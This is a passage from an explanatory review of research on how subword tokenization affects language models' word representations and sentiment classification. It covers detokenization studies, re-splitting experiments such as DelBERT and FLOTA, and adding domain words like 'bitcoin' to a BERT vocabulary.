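Domain words received a more direct test in French. Benamar, Grouin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models*, used CamemBERT and FlauBERT, two French relatives of BERT, on laws, old medical journals and e-mails from customers of the energy company EDF. For ten legal and ten medical terms, they found the five words with the most similar vectors and measured how much of their spelling came from shared pieces:

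overlap = 2 × letters in shared pieces / total letters in both words

"Snakes" (snake + s) and "snake" have an overlap of 10/11, or 0.91, whereas "snakes" and "cars" (car + s) share only the plural ending and have an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap was mostly below 0.5 for the legal terms and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the medical ones. The pieces of a medical term therefore strongly influence where its vector lies relative to others. This can be useful because medical terms with the same Greek or Latin parts often have related meanings, but coin names seldom contain such clues.

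Benamar and colleagues found that the models represented misspelled words very differently from their correct forms, with average similarities from 0.15 to 0.39 depending on the model and domain. Unlike Nayak and colleagues, they saw no clear difference between early and late errors. Adding part-of-speech tags to the input raised the similarity for the e-mails to more than 0.9. I would expect this increase even if the models had learned nothing about the words' meaning, because the misspelled words, such as "cordialement" ("cordially"), kept the same grammatical role and usual place in an e-mail.

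They also looked at four words with different meanings in law and medicine, and found that at least half of each word's ten nearest neighbours were usually the same in both domains. Further training on the domain texts did not separate the meanings. This test concerns shifted meaning rather than splitting. It also covers only four words, one of which, "preuve" ("proof" or "evidence"), means nearly the same thing in both fields.

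### How large language models put words back together

Research since 2024 has moved from measuring the vectors to finding out how models compute them. Most of it concerns models that generate text, such as Meta's Llama. These process text from left to right, so the last piece of a word is the first position where the model has information about the whole word. Researchers call rebuilding the word from its pieces "detokenization".

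In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that have their own token in Llama 2 and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the last piece's vector at each layer with all the embeddings in the vocabulary. At layer 15 of 32, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer.

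Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector of each word's last piece into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, between the fifth and the seventh, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word. This last figure is probably the most relevant to words like "hodl", because it suggests that a model can rebuild many words missing from its vocabulary but fails on a substantial minority.

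Each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last piece of a split word takes much of its information from the earlier pieces in the first two or three layers and takes little from them afterwards. The feedforward networks then supply a representation of the whole word. When the researchers removed the roughly 5% of feedforward updates that matched the word, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. With artificially split country names, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing the matching updates lowered this to 41%, while removing random updates lowered it to 74%.

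Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a sign of the same process. They trained simple classifiers to identify a token and those before it from the token's vector. For the last piece of a split word, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, as though the word's meaning had overwritten its spelling. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, identified part of the mechanism from the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running the model.

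*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how well models represent split words. Busigin and Pinter ran Llama 2 on each word both whole and split, and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors near the end of the network. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". They then copied the output of single components from successful runs into failed ones. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success when the two runs had different first pieces, and copying its feedforward output closed the same share when they had different last pieces.

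A bad split can change what the model predicts next. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, as BERT does, needed five to ten layers to rebuild a word, while those with a newer way of encoding position needed one to five. Busigin and Pinter did not test BERT, but slow rebuilding would fit the gradual improvement that Garí Soler and colleagues saw. Longer words can also be rebuilt in steps. In an example from *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026), the name "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and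 "la". "Lay" appears in the first layer and the whole name in the fifth.

Models differ in how they combine pieces. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) found that in some models, adding the separately computed vectors of two pieces and applying a simple rotation gave a close match to the whole word's vector. In Llama 3, this worked only when the model had processed the two pieces together. Averaging the pieces' vectors can therefore miss information that the model represents. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that vectors derived from pieces such as "air" and "port" identified the right word among 500 candidates at least 98% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% for the first piece alone or a plain average.

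Models can sometimes rebuild a word even when it is split into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way. Google's Gemma 2 lost 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost 2 to 9, but a small Llama 3.2 model lost 31 to 36. Removing the rebuilt words from the models' vectors made the answers worse. Rebuilding can't be the only thing that matters, though, because Yang and colleagues could recover fewer of the original tokens from Qwen2.5 than from Llama 3.2, even though Qwen2.5 lost less accuracy.

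Nearly all these experiments split words that normally have their own token, because researchers need the whole word's vector for comparison. Such words are common, and the model represents them well. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they could not test the rare words, technical terms and names that are always split, which are the words that matter for cryptocurrency forums.

### From a poor vector to a wrong label

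A poor word vector does not always lead to a wrong sentiment label. In "Bitcoin fell again today", the polarity comes from "fell", so a classifier could label the sentence correctly even if its vector for "Bitcoin" captured little of the word's meaning. In "I will hodl", the split word carries the polarity, so a poor vector is more likely to cause an error.

Similarity scores are also a poor guide to sentiment classification. WordNet groups words by the kind of thing they refer to, so "gain" and "loss" can be close together, and a model could match WordNet well and still confuse good news with bad. Even a misplaced vector can contain the information a classifier needs. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell words with meaningful parts from words without them. When given the sum of the vectors for a word's pieces, it scored above 80% in every model, even where that sum did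 not line up with the vector for the whole word. Fine-tuning can teach a sentiment classifier to use such information.

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, looked for a link between split words and wrong answers in four large language models on seven tasks. Inputs that a model answered wrongly contained significantly more split words in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task. None of the 12 involved sorting short questions by type, the task most like sentiment classification. A second measure, which counts a split word as worse when its pieces are hard for the model to predict, showed a significant link in 17 combinations, but it measures unfamiliarity as well as splitting. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization "a weak cause" of errors and claim only a correlation.

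## Experiments that change only where words are split

The correlation that Pawar and colleagues found can't show that splitting causes errors. Researchers can test whether it does by giving one model the same word split in two different ways. With BERT, they can bypass the tokenizer and choose the split themselves, because the vocabulary often contains several sets of pieces that spell the same word.

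### Amazon words split at their stems

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, ran this experiment on sentiment. Their dataset contains 239,727 words from Amazon reviews, each made of a stem with prefixes or suffixes, such as "overpriced" and "megafavorite". For each word, they calculated the share of reviews containing it that had four or five stars, excluding three-star reviews. They labeled the top third of words by this share positive and the bottom third negative. These labels are noisy because a neutral word can fall in the bottom third just by being common in reviews of bad products. People classified a sample of 100 words with 71% accuracy.

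Hofmann and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the label from the word alone, without the review. One version received the words as BERT's tokenizer splits them. The other, DelBERT, received them split into stems and affixes (prefixes and suffixes), using only tokens already in BERT's vocabulary. They trained each version with 20 random seeds, since fine-tuning results vary slightly between runs, and tested it on words held out from training. They also ran two topic tasks, with words from scientific papers and from Reddit, and trained versions that received only the stems or only the affixes. The table gives F1 scores.

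| Task | BERT's own split | Stems and affixes | Stems only | Affixes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: positive or negative | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.539 |
| Papers: physics or computer science | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.603 |
| Reddit: entertainment or discussion | 0.664 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.596 |

On the Amazon words, better splits raised F1 by 0.015. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.002, so the gain is small but real. If human accuracy is the upper limit, the new splits close about a sixth of the gap between BERT and people. That limit is uncertain by several points because human accuracy was estimated from a sample of 100 words.

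Sentiment gained less than either topic task. A stem often indicates the topic by itself, but polarity can depend on how the stem and affix combine. For example, "un" makes "amusing" negative but "biased" positive. Without affixes, the classifier did much worse than ordinary BERT on the Amazon words, though it did about as well or better on topics. The Amazon gains were largest for prefixes that can change a word's polarity, such as "non", "anti" and "mal".

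Changing where a word is split can greatly change how it is classified. BERT's tokenizer splits "superannoying" into "super", "##ann", "##oy" and "##ing", and the classifier gave the correct label, negative, an average probability of only 0.278. With "annoying" kept whole, the probability was 0.967. For "overseasoned", the tokenizer takes "overseas" as the longest match, though its meaning is unrelated, and leaves "##oned". The correct label got 0.219 with that split and 0.956 when the split fell between "over" and "seasoned". With two labels, a probability below 0.5 means a wrong answer, so both words went from wrong to right. Hofmann and colleagues picked these examples because they showed the most extreme differences. The average gain of 0.015 is a much better guide to the effect across a whole dataset.

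For words with prefixes, the experiment changes slightly more than the position of the cut. BERT's vocabulary rarely contains a stem in its "##" form, so DelBERT puts a hyphen after the prefix and then uses the stem's ordinary token, as if the reviewer had typed "super-annoying". Some of the gain may therefore come from using the embedding of an independent word. Across the three tasks, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points for prefixes and 1.3 for suffixes, which need no hyphen. But BERT's tokenizer also breaks the stem in about 90% of words with a prefix, compared with half of those with a suffix, so prefixed words had more to gain regardless of the hyphen.

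### Stored and computed meanings

Hofmann and colleagues explain the small average with a theory from research on how people process words. A model can either store a word's meaning or compute it from the word's pieces. "Realize" has its own token in BERT, so its embedding can hold the meaning. "Mobilize" becomes "mob", "##ili" and "##ze", which look useless, but the word occurs 6,904 times in English Wikipedia. BERT has had many chances to learn what those pieces mean together, and can store this in the weights of its layers. "Templatize" becomes "te", "##mp", "##lat" and "##ize" and never occurs in Wikipedia, so BERT has to compute its meaning from pieces that carry little information about it.

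If this is right, where a word is split should matter for rare words but hardly at all for frequent ones. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by grouping the words into those that occurred up to 5 times, 6 to 500 times, and more than 500 times. Splitting at stems and affixes gave higher accuracy in the two rarer groups. For the most frequent words, it made little difference on the topic tasks, and BERT's own split did better on the Amazon words. Their explanation is that BERT has learned to associate the meaning of a frequent word with its usual pieces, and can't use that association when the word is split differently, even at stems and affixes.

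Newer models seem to store meanings in a similar way. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. They propose that large language models develop an implicit vocabulary that links such groups of tokens to meanings.

Nobody seems to have run the frequency test on cryptocurrency words, so applying the theory to them is inference. Bitcoin was almost ten years old when Google released BERT, and Wikipedia covered it widely. The word was probably at least as common there as "finalize", which BERT also splits and which occurs 2,540 times. If so, BERT had a good chance to store a meaning for the sequence "bit", "##co", "##in", and this unusual split may do little harm. Uniswap, an exchange, launched in November 2018, a month after BERT's release, so BERT has no stored meaning for the name and can only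 compute one.

A better split can't help with coined names such as "ethereum", but it could help with compounds. "Stablecoin", a coin designed to keep a steady price, was still rare in 2018, and BERT's tokenizer probably splits it into "stable", "##co" and "##in". Splitting it into "stable" and "coin" would give the model most of the meaning. Rare compounds and words with prefixes are the main candidates for improvement.

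The Amazon test is also harder than most work with forum posts, because its classifiers had not seen the test words before and were given each one without a surrounding sentence. In labelled cryptocurrency posts, common coin names and slang appear many times and with other words around them, so splitting those terms badly probably hurts classification less than it did in the Amazon test.

### A rule that looks for the longest piece anywhere

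Splitting words as DelBERT does requires lists of prefixes, suffixes and stems. Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties*, tried a simpler rule called FLOTA ("few longest token approximation"). It finds the longest vocabulary entry anywhere in the word, not only at the beginning, removes it, and repeats the search on what remains. After a set number of pieces, it stops and discards the rest of the word. BERT's tokenizer splits "undesirable" into "und", "es", "ira" and "ble", whereas FLOTA finds "desirable" first and then "un".

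Hofmann and colleagues checked these splits on about 11,000 English words made of two known parts, both in BERT's vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer split 66% of the words correctly, and FLOTA split 90% correctly.

They then fine-tuned three models to sort the titles of scientific papers into 20 subfields. They built three small datasets of 2,000 titles and three large ones of 20,000, and used 60% of each for training. These are the average F1 scores on the test titles:

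| Model | Small sets, usual split | Small sets, FLOTA | Large sets, usual split | Large sets, FLOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.470 | 0.485 | 0.659 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 | 0.324 | 0.382 | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| XLNet | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.641 | 0.646 |

BERT's gain almost disappeared with ten times as many titles, perhaps because it then had enough examples to learn what its usual pieces mean together. GPT-2, whose tokenizer produced the fewest correct splits, gained the most. XLNet, which uses a unigram tokenizer and already had the best splits, saw its performance fall on the small sets.

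FLOTA helped much more when Hofmann and colleagues deleted 30% of the spaces between words in the test titles. On the large sets, BERT scored 0.554 with its usual splits and 0.632 with FLOTA. A tokenizer that works from left to right can split joined words in the wrong places, while FLOTA can still find a long word in the middle. Hashtags such as "#buythedip" also join words, so this may be the most useful result for social media posts.

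Discarding part of a word is riskier for sentiment classification than for topic classification. When FLOTA kept only one piece per word, BERT's F1 on the small datasets was less than 0.02 below its best FLOTA score, since the subject can usually be identified from the longest piece. In sentiment classification, the same setting would reduce "undesirable" to "desirable" and reverse its polarity.

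FLOTA did badly in word similarity tests by Garí Soler and colleagues. BERT's rank correlation (times 100) fell from 43 to 34 for pairs of split nouns with one sense, and from 33 to 16 for pairs of split verbs with several senses. They attribute this partly to FLOTA sometimes dropping part of a word, which affected 10% to 21% of the pairs that contained a split word, depending on the type of word. These pairs mostly scored worse. Scores were also lower than with BERT's usual splits where the words stayed complete. They attribute this to the unfamiliar splits, which were absent from BERT's pretraining, and to the lack of fine-tuning, which BERT did receive in the title experiment.

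The second reason fits the theory of stored meanings. BERT splits "bitcoin" into "bit", "##co" and "##in", while FLOTA's rule should split it into "bit" and "coin". If BERT has stored the word's meaning under the original three pieces, the new split, though it looks obviously better, would make that meaning unavailable until fine-tuning taught the model the new pair.

### What a word gains from having its own token

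Changing where a word is split doesn't show how the model would treat the word if it had never been split. Comparing words that have their own token with words that don't can't show this either, because words with their own token are also more frequent. Training two models whose vocabularies differ by a single token would work, but repeating this for thousands of words would take far too much compute.

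Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, avoid this problem by comparing tokens on either side of the vocabulary cutoff. Tokens enter a vocabulary one at a time until it reaches its set size, so the last tokens included and the first ones left out have nearly the same frequency. If the model predicts the text of the included tokens much better, with a sudden drop at the cutoff, having a token must be the cause. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to compare people just above and just below the threshold for a benefit.

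Lesci and colleagues trained their own models because developers seldom publish which tokens would have entered the vocabulary next. They compared about 5,000 tokens around the vocabulary cutoff, measuring the average log probability the model gave each token's letters in real text. In a model with 57 million parameters, this was −7.72 for tokens just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside it, or typical probabilities of about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 40,000. Having a token therefore made the same letters roughly 17 times as likely.

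In their largest model, with 850 million parameters, the factor was only about 2.7. The effect was smaller at 340 million parameters than at 57 million but changed little between 340 million and 850 million, so using a larger model may not remove it. Further training didn't remove it either. In the small model, it dropped sharply early in training and then slowly grew.

The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens than with one of 32,000. Lesci and colleagues suggest this is because text near the 8,000-token cutoff is more frequent, so the model trains on it more often, even in pieces. Hofmann and colleagues' theory would predict the same result.

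This is the strongest evidence that splitting in itself changes what a model learns, because these models trained with the splits from the start and had all of training to adapt to them. However, the factor of 17 is weak evidence about sentiment errors, because it measures how well a model predicts a word. A model has to make three correct predictions to write "bitcoin" in three pieces, but a sentiment classifier is given all three pieces as input.

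### Large language models given unusual splits

Researchers can re-split a large language model's entire prompt and count how many more answers it gets wrong. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this on 20 English benchmarks, either breaking tokens at random into smaller valid ones or splitting the text into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows what percentage of its normal score each model lost.

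| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7 billion | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3, 8 billion | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23.8% | 41.0% |

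These losses are modest for such a severe change, but they slightly understate the damage because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On a set of yes-or-no questions, random splits lowered Llama 3.1's score from 86.2% to 67.0%. The model kept 78% of its score but less than half of its lead over guessing.

Zheng and colleagues found that much of this robustness comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Before this training, models responded to prompts split into single characters with garbled text such as "I aam glade", though the content sometimes fit the question. The models probably treat the unusual splits as misspellings and continue in the same style. A classifier that outputs only a label would not have this problem.

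Some tolerance of re-split words also develops earlier, during pretraining. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo 2 through pretraining and compared its internal vectors for normal and re-split versions of the same programming problems. The vectors grew more alike in every layer examined except the last, where they moved apart. They never became identical, and changing the split could still change whether the model solved a problem.

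A model's usual way of splitting text isn't always the best one. Llama 3.1 groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The usual splitting clearly caused errors in this large model, but the position of each digit matters far more in arithmetic than in judging the sentiment of a post.

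Stronger models generally cope better with unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues' three models rank in the same order for robustness as for normal accuracy, and Jain and colleagues found that models with better normal scores usually also did better on re-split prompts. Ghosh and Jyothi argue, however, that robustness does not come from strength alone, because Gemma 3 had the highest normal scores in their tests but lost more than Qwen3 when the text was split into single characters. It is less clear whether size alone helps, because the models with billions of parameters also differ in their makers, training data and tokenizers. These tests don't include the leading commercial models, probably because their makers let outsiders send text but not choose the tokens.

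Ghosh and Jyothi's English data provide the most relevant result for text full of split words. They tested which questions a model still answered correctly after random re-splitting, controlling for whether it had answered them correctly before. The odds of a correct answer were about 10% lower with an extra 0.1 tokens per word in the tokenizer's normal split. Finely split questions also contain rarer words, so this doesn't prove that the normal splits lowered the odds. But it suggests that results from ordinary English may be too optimistic for forum slang.

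Models can also learn to tolerate different splits. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on text split in several ways and found that this made them less sensitive to how words are split. Fine-tuning on English text alone also reduced this sensitivity in other languages. *LiteToken* (2026) reports that pretrained models can often handle, without extra training, the new splits that result when developers remove rarely used tokens from the vocabulary.

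### When the split word is the target of the sentiment

A post such as "selling my ethereum for bitcoin" is negative about ethereum and positive about bitcoin. Aspect-based sentiment analysis assigns a separate polarity to each thing a text mentions. Splitting could matter more for this task than for ordinary classification, because the model has to connect an opinion with a particular word, often a name that has been split into several pieces.

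*Syntax-Guided Domain Adaptation for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2022) describes a BERT model that labels every token separately. In a restaurant review, the model received the name of a dish, apparently calamari, as "cal", "ama" and "ri", and labelled the first and last pieces positive but the middle one neutral. Allowing only one label per word could prevent such contradictions. The example doesn't show that the model would have judged the dish correctly if the word had been whole.

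Chu, So and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on financial posts in *Multiword target-independent transformer-based model for financial sentiment analysis in colloquial Cantonese*. They collected messages from Hong Kong discussion forums and labelled 5,178 mentions of shares, indices and other investments as bullish, bearish or neutral. The Chinese version of BERT usually treats each character as a token, so it splits the four-character name of the Hang Seng Index into four. The researchers replaced each name with a single new token that meant only "investment 1", "investment 2" and so on. F1 rose from 0.634 to 0.689 with their best classifier for posts about one to four investments. It rose from 0.626 to 0.722 with the same method and a model trained only on posts about a single investment.

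These gains are several times larger than DelBERT's on the Amazon words, but the placeholder hides the name as well as joining its pieces. Chu and colleagues note that Chinese investment names tend to sound positive, which can mislead a classifier, and that a placeholder works equally well for investments that were not in the training posts. Either effect could explain much of the improvement. In a cryptocurrency post, replacing "binance" with a placeholder would remove the misleading "bin", along with anything the model had learned about the exchange.

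There seems to be no study of aspect-based sentiment that keeps the target word and changes only how it splits. A close substitute would be to replace each name in Chu and colleagues' data with a meaningless placeholder made of as many tokens as the original. If F1 rose as much as it did with the single-token placeholder, the benefit would come mainly from hiding the names rather than from avoiding splits.

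## Adding domain words to the vocabulary

The placeholders in the Cantonese experiment turned each investment's name into one token but hid the name. Vocabulary extension makes the name one token without hiding it. For example, a researcher adds "bitcoin" to the tokenizer's vocabulary and gives it its own row in the embedding table. The software makes this easy, but filling the new row with useful numbers is harder.

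### From a list of split words to a trained model

The researcher first runs the tokenizer over a large collection of posts and lists the words it splits, most frequent first. On a cryptocurrency forum, names such as "bitcoin" and "ethereum" would probably come near the top, followed by slang such as "hodl", then many misspellings and rarely mentioned coins. The researcher then decides how many of the listed words to add. Researchers have added as few as twelve tokens for cryptocurrency posts and from 700 to 10,000 for other domains.

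In Hugging Face's libraries, one command adds the chosen words to the tokenizer and another enlarges the embedding table. Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* demonstrates both with "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" from *The Lord of the Rings*, and warns that the new rows aren't useful yet because they haven't been trained. The first command skips any word that already has a token, as a user found with "committed" in the forum thread *Add new tokens for subwords*. Each new word adds 768 numbers to the embedding table in the smaller BERT, so 10,000 words add 7.68 million.

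The new embedding rows then need starting values, and the model needs training. It can be fine-tuned on labelled posts straight away or pretrained further on unlabelled posts first.

Frequency is the simplest way to choose words. Hong and colleagues ran byte-pair encoding on the texts of the task itself and added the resulting tokens in the order of their merges, so the most frequent came first. But a word can be frequent on a forum merely because it is frequent everywhere. Sachidananda, Kessler and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Domain Adaptation of Language Models via Adaptive Tokenization*, looked instead for sequences of pieces that are more typical of the domain than of general text. For a sequence *s*, they calculated

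P(*s*) = occurrences of *s* / occurrences of *s* without its last piece

in both collections, and scored the sequence by

R(*s*) = P_domain(*s*) × log(P_domain(*s*) / P_general(*s*))

RoBERTa splits "oboe" into "ob" and "oe". If "oe" followed "ob" 60% of the time in texts about classical music but only 1% of the time in general text, where "ob" more often begins "obama", the score would be 0.6 × log(60), or about 2.5 with natural logarithms. If the share were 60% in both collections, the score would be 0. The published procedure scores only sequences that occur in both collections, so it would miss the name of a cryptocurrency newer than the general text.

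Neither method measures whether a word carries sentiment. "Bitcoin" would rank high on both lists, although the polarity of a post about bitcoin usually comes from other words. A rarer word such as "rekt", slang for having lost a lot of money, could matter more for sentiment classification and still rank too low to be added.

### Starting values for the new row

The crudest option is to draw the numbers at random, usually from a distribution with the same average and spread as the existing table. The new row then looks like a typical token but resembles no token in particular. The most common alternative is the mean of the embeddings of the word's old pieces:

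e_new = (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_k) / k

Here is what both do to "bitcoin", with invented embeddings of three numbers instead of 768:

| Row | Embedding |
|---|---|
| bit | (0.6, 0.0, 0.3) |
| ##co | (0.0, 0.3, 0.3) |
| ##in | (0.3, 0.3, 0.0) |
| bitcoin, mean of the pieces | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) |
| bitcoin, one possible random draw | (−0.2, 0.4, −0.3) |

The mean has cosine similarities of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.86 with the three pieces. The random row has −0.58, 0.13 and 0.26, and another draw would give quite different figures. The sum of the pieces points in the same direction as their mean but is three times as long. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, use the mean so that new rows have about the same length as old ones.

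The mean works best when the pieces relate to the word's meaning. The mean of "block" and "##chain" is a sensible start for "blockchain", but the mean for "bitcoin" combines "bit", in the sense of a small amount, with two meaningless fragments. Sachidananda and colleagues warn that when none of the pieces relates to the word's meaning in the domain, fine-tuning the new row may also shift unrelated tokens with similar embeddings.

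Adding "bitcoin" to the vocabulary can also lose what BERT has already learned about the word, because any meaning it has stored is tied to the word's three usual pieces in their usual order. Initializing the new word's vector as the average of the pieces' vectors keeps some information about the pieces but not their order, while a randomly initialized vector keeps neither.

Kaplan and colleagues designed Tokens2Words to recover that stored meaning, building on their research into how models rebuild words. The method runs the word's old pieces through the model, finds the earliest layer in which the last piece's vector represents the whole word, and converts that vector into an embedding. FOCUS uses a weighted sum of existing embeddings, giving more weight to tokens that are close to the new word in a separate set of word vectors. Sachidananda and colleagues trained their own word vectors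 and learned a mapping from them to RoBERTa's embeddings.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TokAlign++*, replace a model's entire vocabulary instead of extending it. They treat the old and new token lists as two languages and build a dictionary between them, using token vectors that are either learned from which tokens occur together or taken from the model's last layer. Tokens that appear in both lists keep their embeddings, and every other new token receives a copy of its closest match's embedding. The first half of training adjusts only the embeddings and the output layer, and the second half adjusts the whole model. Li and colleagues recovered the original performance in as few as 1,000 training steps. If two coin names such as "ethereum" and "dogecoin" had the same closest match, however, they would start with identical embeddings, and the model could not distinguish them until training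 had separated those embeddings.

For English words, the extra effort rarely seems worthwhile. Sachidananda and colleagues found no significant difference between their mapping and the plain mean, although the mapping took 4 hours 55 minutes to prepare and the mean took 1 hour 18 minutes. Mehta and colleagues compared random rows, the mean, FOCUS and Tokens2Words in fourteen languages on Qwen3, a large model from Alibaba. FOCUS did poorly throughout, and the mean did best for languages in the Latin alphabet. Tokens2Words did best by around 20 points in several languages with other scripts, where the old pieces are often fragments of single characters and their mean carries little information.

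### Why rare tokens stay poorly trained

Suppose a researcher adds "rugpull", slang for developers who abandon a project and keep the money, to the vocabulary, and 50 of 10,000 labelled posts contain it. Fine-tuning goes through the posts three times in batches of 32, which makes about 940 updates to the model. At most 150 of those updates use a post containing the word.

Each update is also tiny. With a typical learning rate of 0.00002, those 50 posts might move each number in the row by a few thousandths in total, while most numbers in BERT's embedding table are a few hundredths in size. This rough estimate suggests that a row that starts out random will still be mostly random after training. The layers above can learn to use the row as an arbitrary code for the word, but from 50 posts they may learn little more than whether those particular posts were positive or negative.

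Without the new token, the model would have read the word in those 50 posts as pieces whose embeddings pretraining had already adjusted many thousands of times, through other words that contain them. Rare words, which tokenizers split worst, therefore also provide the fewest examples for training a new embedding row. "Bitcoin" would occur often enough in a large collection to train its row properly, but it may need a new row less, because BERT had more chances to learn its pieces.

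Hong and colleagues limited the number of added tokens because infrequent ones might stay poorly trained. They also changed the training to keep the new embeddings from overfitting the labelled texts.

### Added tokens inside other words

Adding a token can also make the tokenizer worse at splitting words it used to handle well. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, an added token can match inside a longer word unless the "single_word" setting is turned on, and it is off by default. In its example, an added "ing" matches inside "tokenizing".

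ETH is the ticker of Ethereum's currency, so "eth" is an obvious candidate for a cryptocurrency vocabulary. With the default setting, the tokenizer finds it in ordinary English:

| Word | Normally | After adding "eth" |
|---|---|---|
| together | one token | tog + eth + er |
| method | one token | m + eth + od |
| whether | one token | wh + eth + er |
| something | one token | som + eth + ing |

BERT's tokenizer may further split the pieces left before an added "eth", such as "tog" and "som". It also treats the text right after an added token as the start of a new word and drops its "##" mark, as a user shows in the forum thread *Adding new tokens while preserving tokenization of adjacent tokens*. "Together" would therefore end in the separate word "er" instead of the continuation "##er". The classifier would lose some of the most common words in English, and it would train the embedding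 row for "eth" mostly on posts unrelated to Ethereum.

Adding tokens can break up words that already had their own token. In the thread *"Add_tokens" breaks words when encoding*, a user added "ryp" to the tokenizer of a small GPT-2 model, which then split "crypt", previously a single token, into "c", "ryp" and "t". In *DistilBert tokenization does not work as expected*, another user found that the extended tokenizer of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, split "inspect" into "insp", "ec" and "##t" even though "inspect" had its own token.

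Turning on "single_word" restored "crypt" and would also protect "together" and "method". The setting has a drawback on forums, where people build new words out of old ones. An added "hodl" would no longer match in "hodling", and "eth" would no longer match in "ethusd" or "eth2", because the rule counts digits as part of a word. "eth" would still match in "$eth" and "#eth". Capitals don't affect matching in uncased BERT, because the tokenizer normally lowercases text before looking for added words.

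The effect of whole-word matching depends on the language and the kind of token. In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, Chaudhary (2026) added 31,753 Nepali strings to Llama 3's tokenizer. This reduced the number of tokens Nepali text needed from 2.58 to 1.03 times the number for the same text in English. But without whole-word matching, 21% of the matches started in the middle of a word. With it, few of the strings ever matched, and the ratio rose back to 2.49. Whole-word matching would probably prevent far fewer matches for words like "bitcoin" and "hodl" added to an English tokenizer, because they mostly appear between spaces or punctuation marks.

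Very short tokens seem to do the most harm. Mehta and colleagues had their program add both whole words and fragments, then tried removing every fragment shorter than three characters. Accuracy on reading comprehension questions rose from 55.0% to 68.2% in Gujarati and from 49.0% to 62.5% in Odia, while the text grew only about 1% longer. "Eth" has three letters, so this filter would have kept it.

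### Tests on classification

Hong and colleagues reported large gains from extension in 2021. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks with and without new tokens, averaging five runs of each. Their program, AVocaDo, also runs every training text through the model twice, once with the old pieces and once with the new tokens. It adds a penalty to the training objective unless the two versions of a text produce more similar vectors than two different texts do. This links the new tokens to what the model had already learned about the old pieces. The scores are F1 × 100:

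| Task | Tokens added | BERT | New tokens, no penalty | New tokens and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt: chemicals and proteins | 1,600 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| ACL-ARC: purpose of a citation | 700 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| HyperPartisan: one-sided news | 2,850 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,300 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 68.5 |

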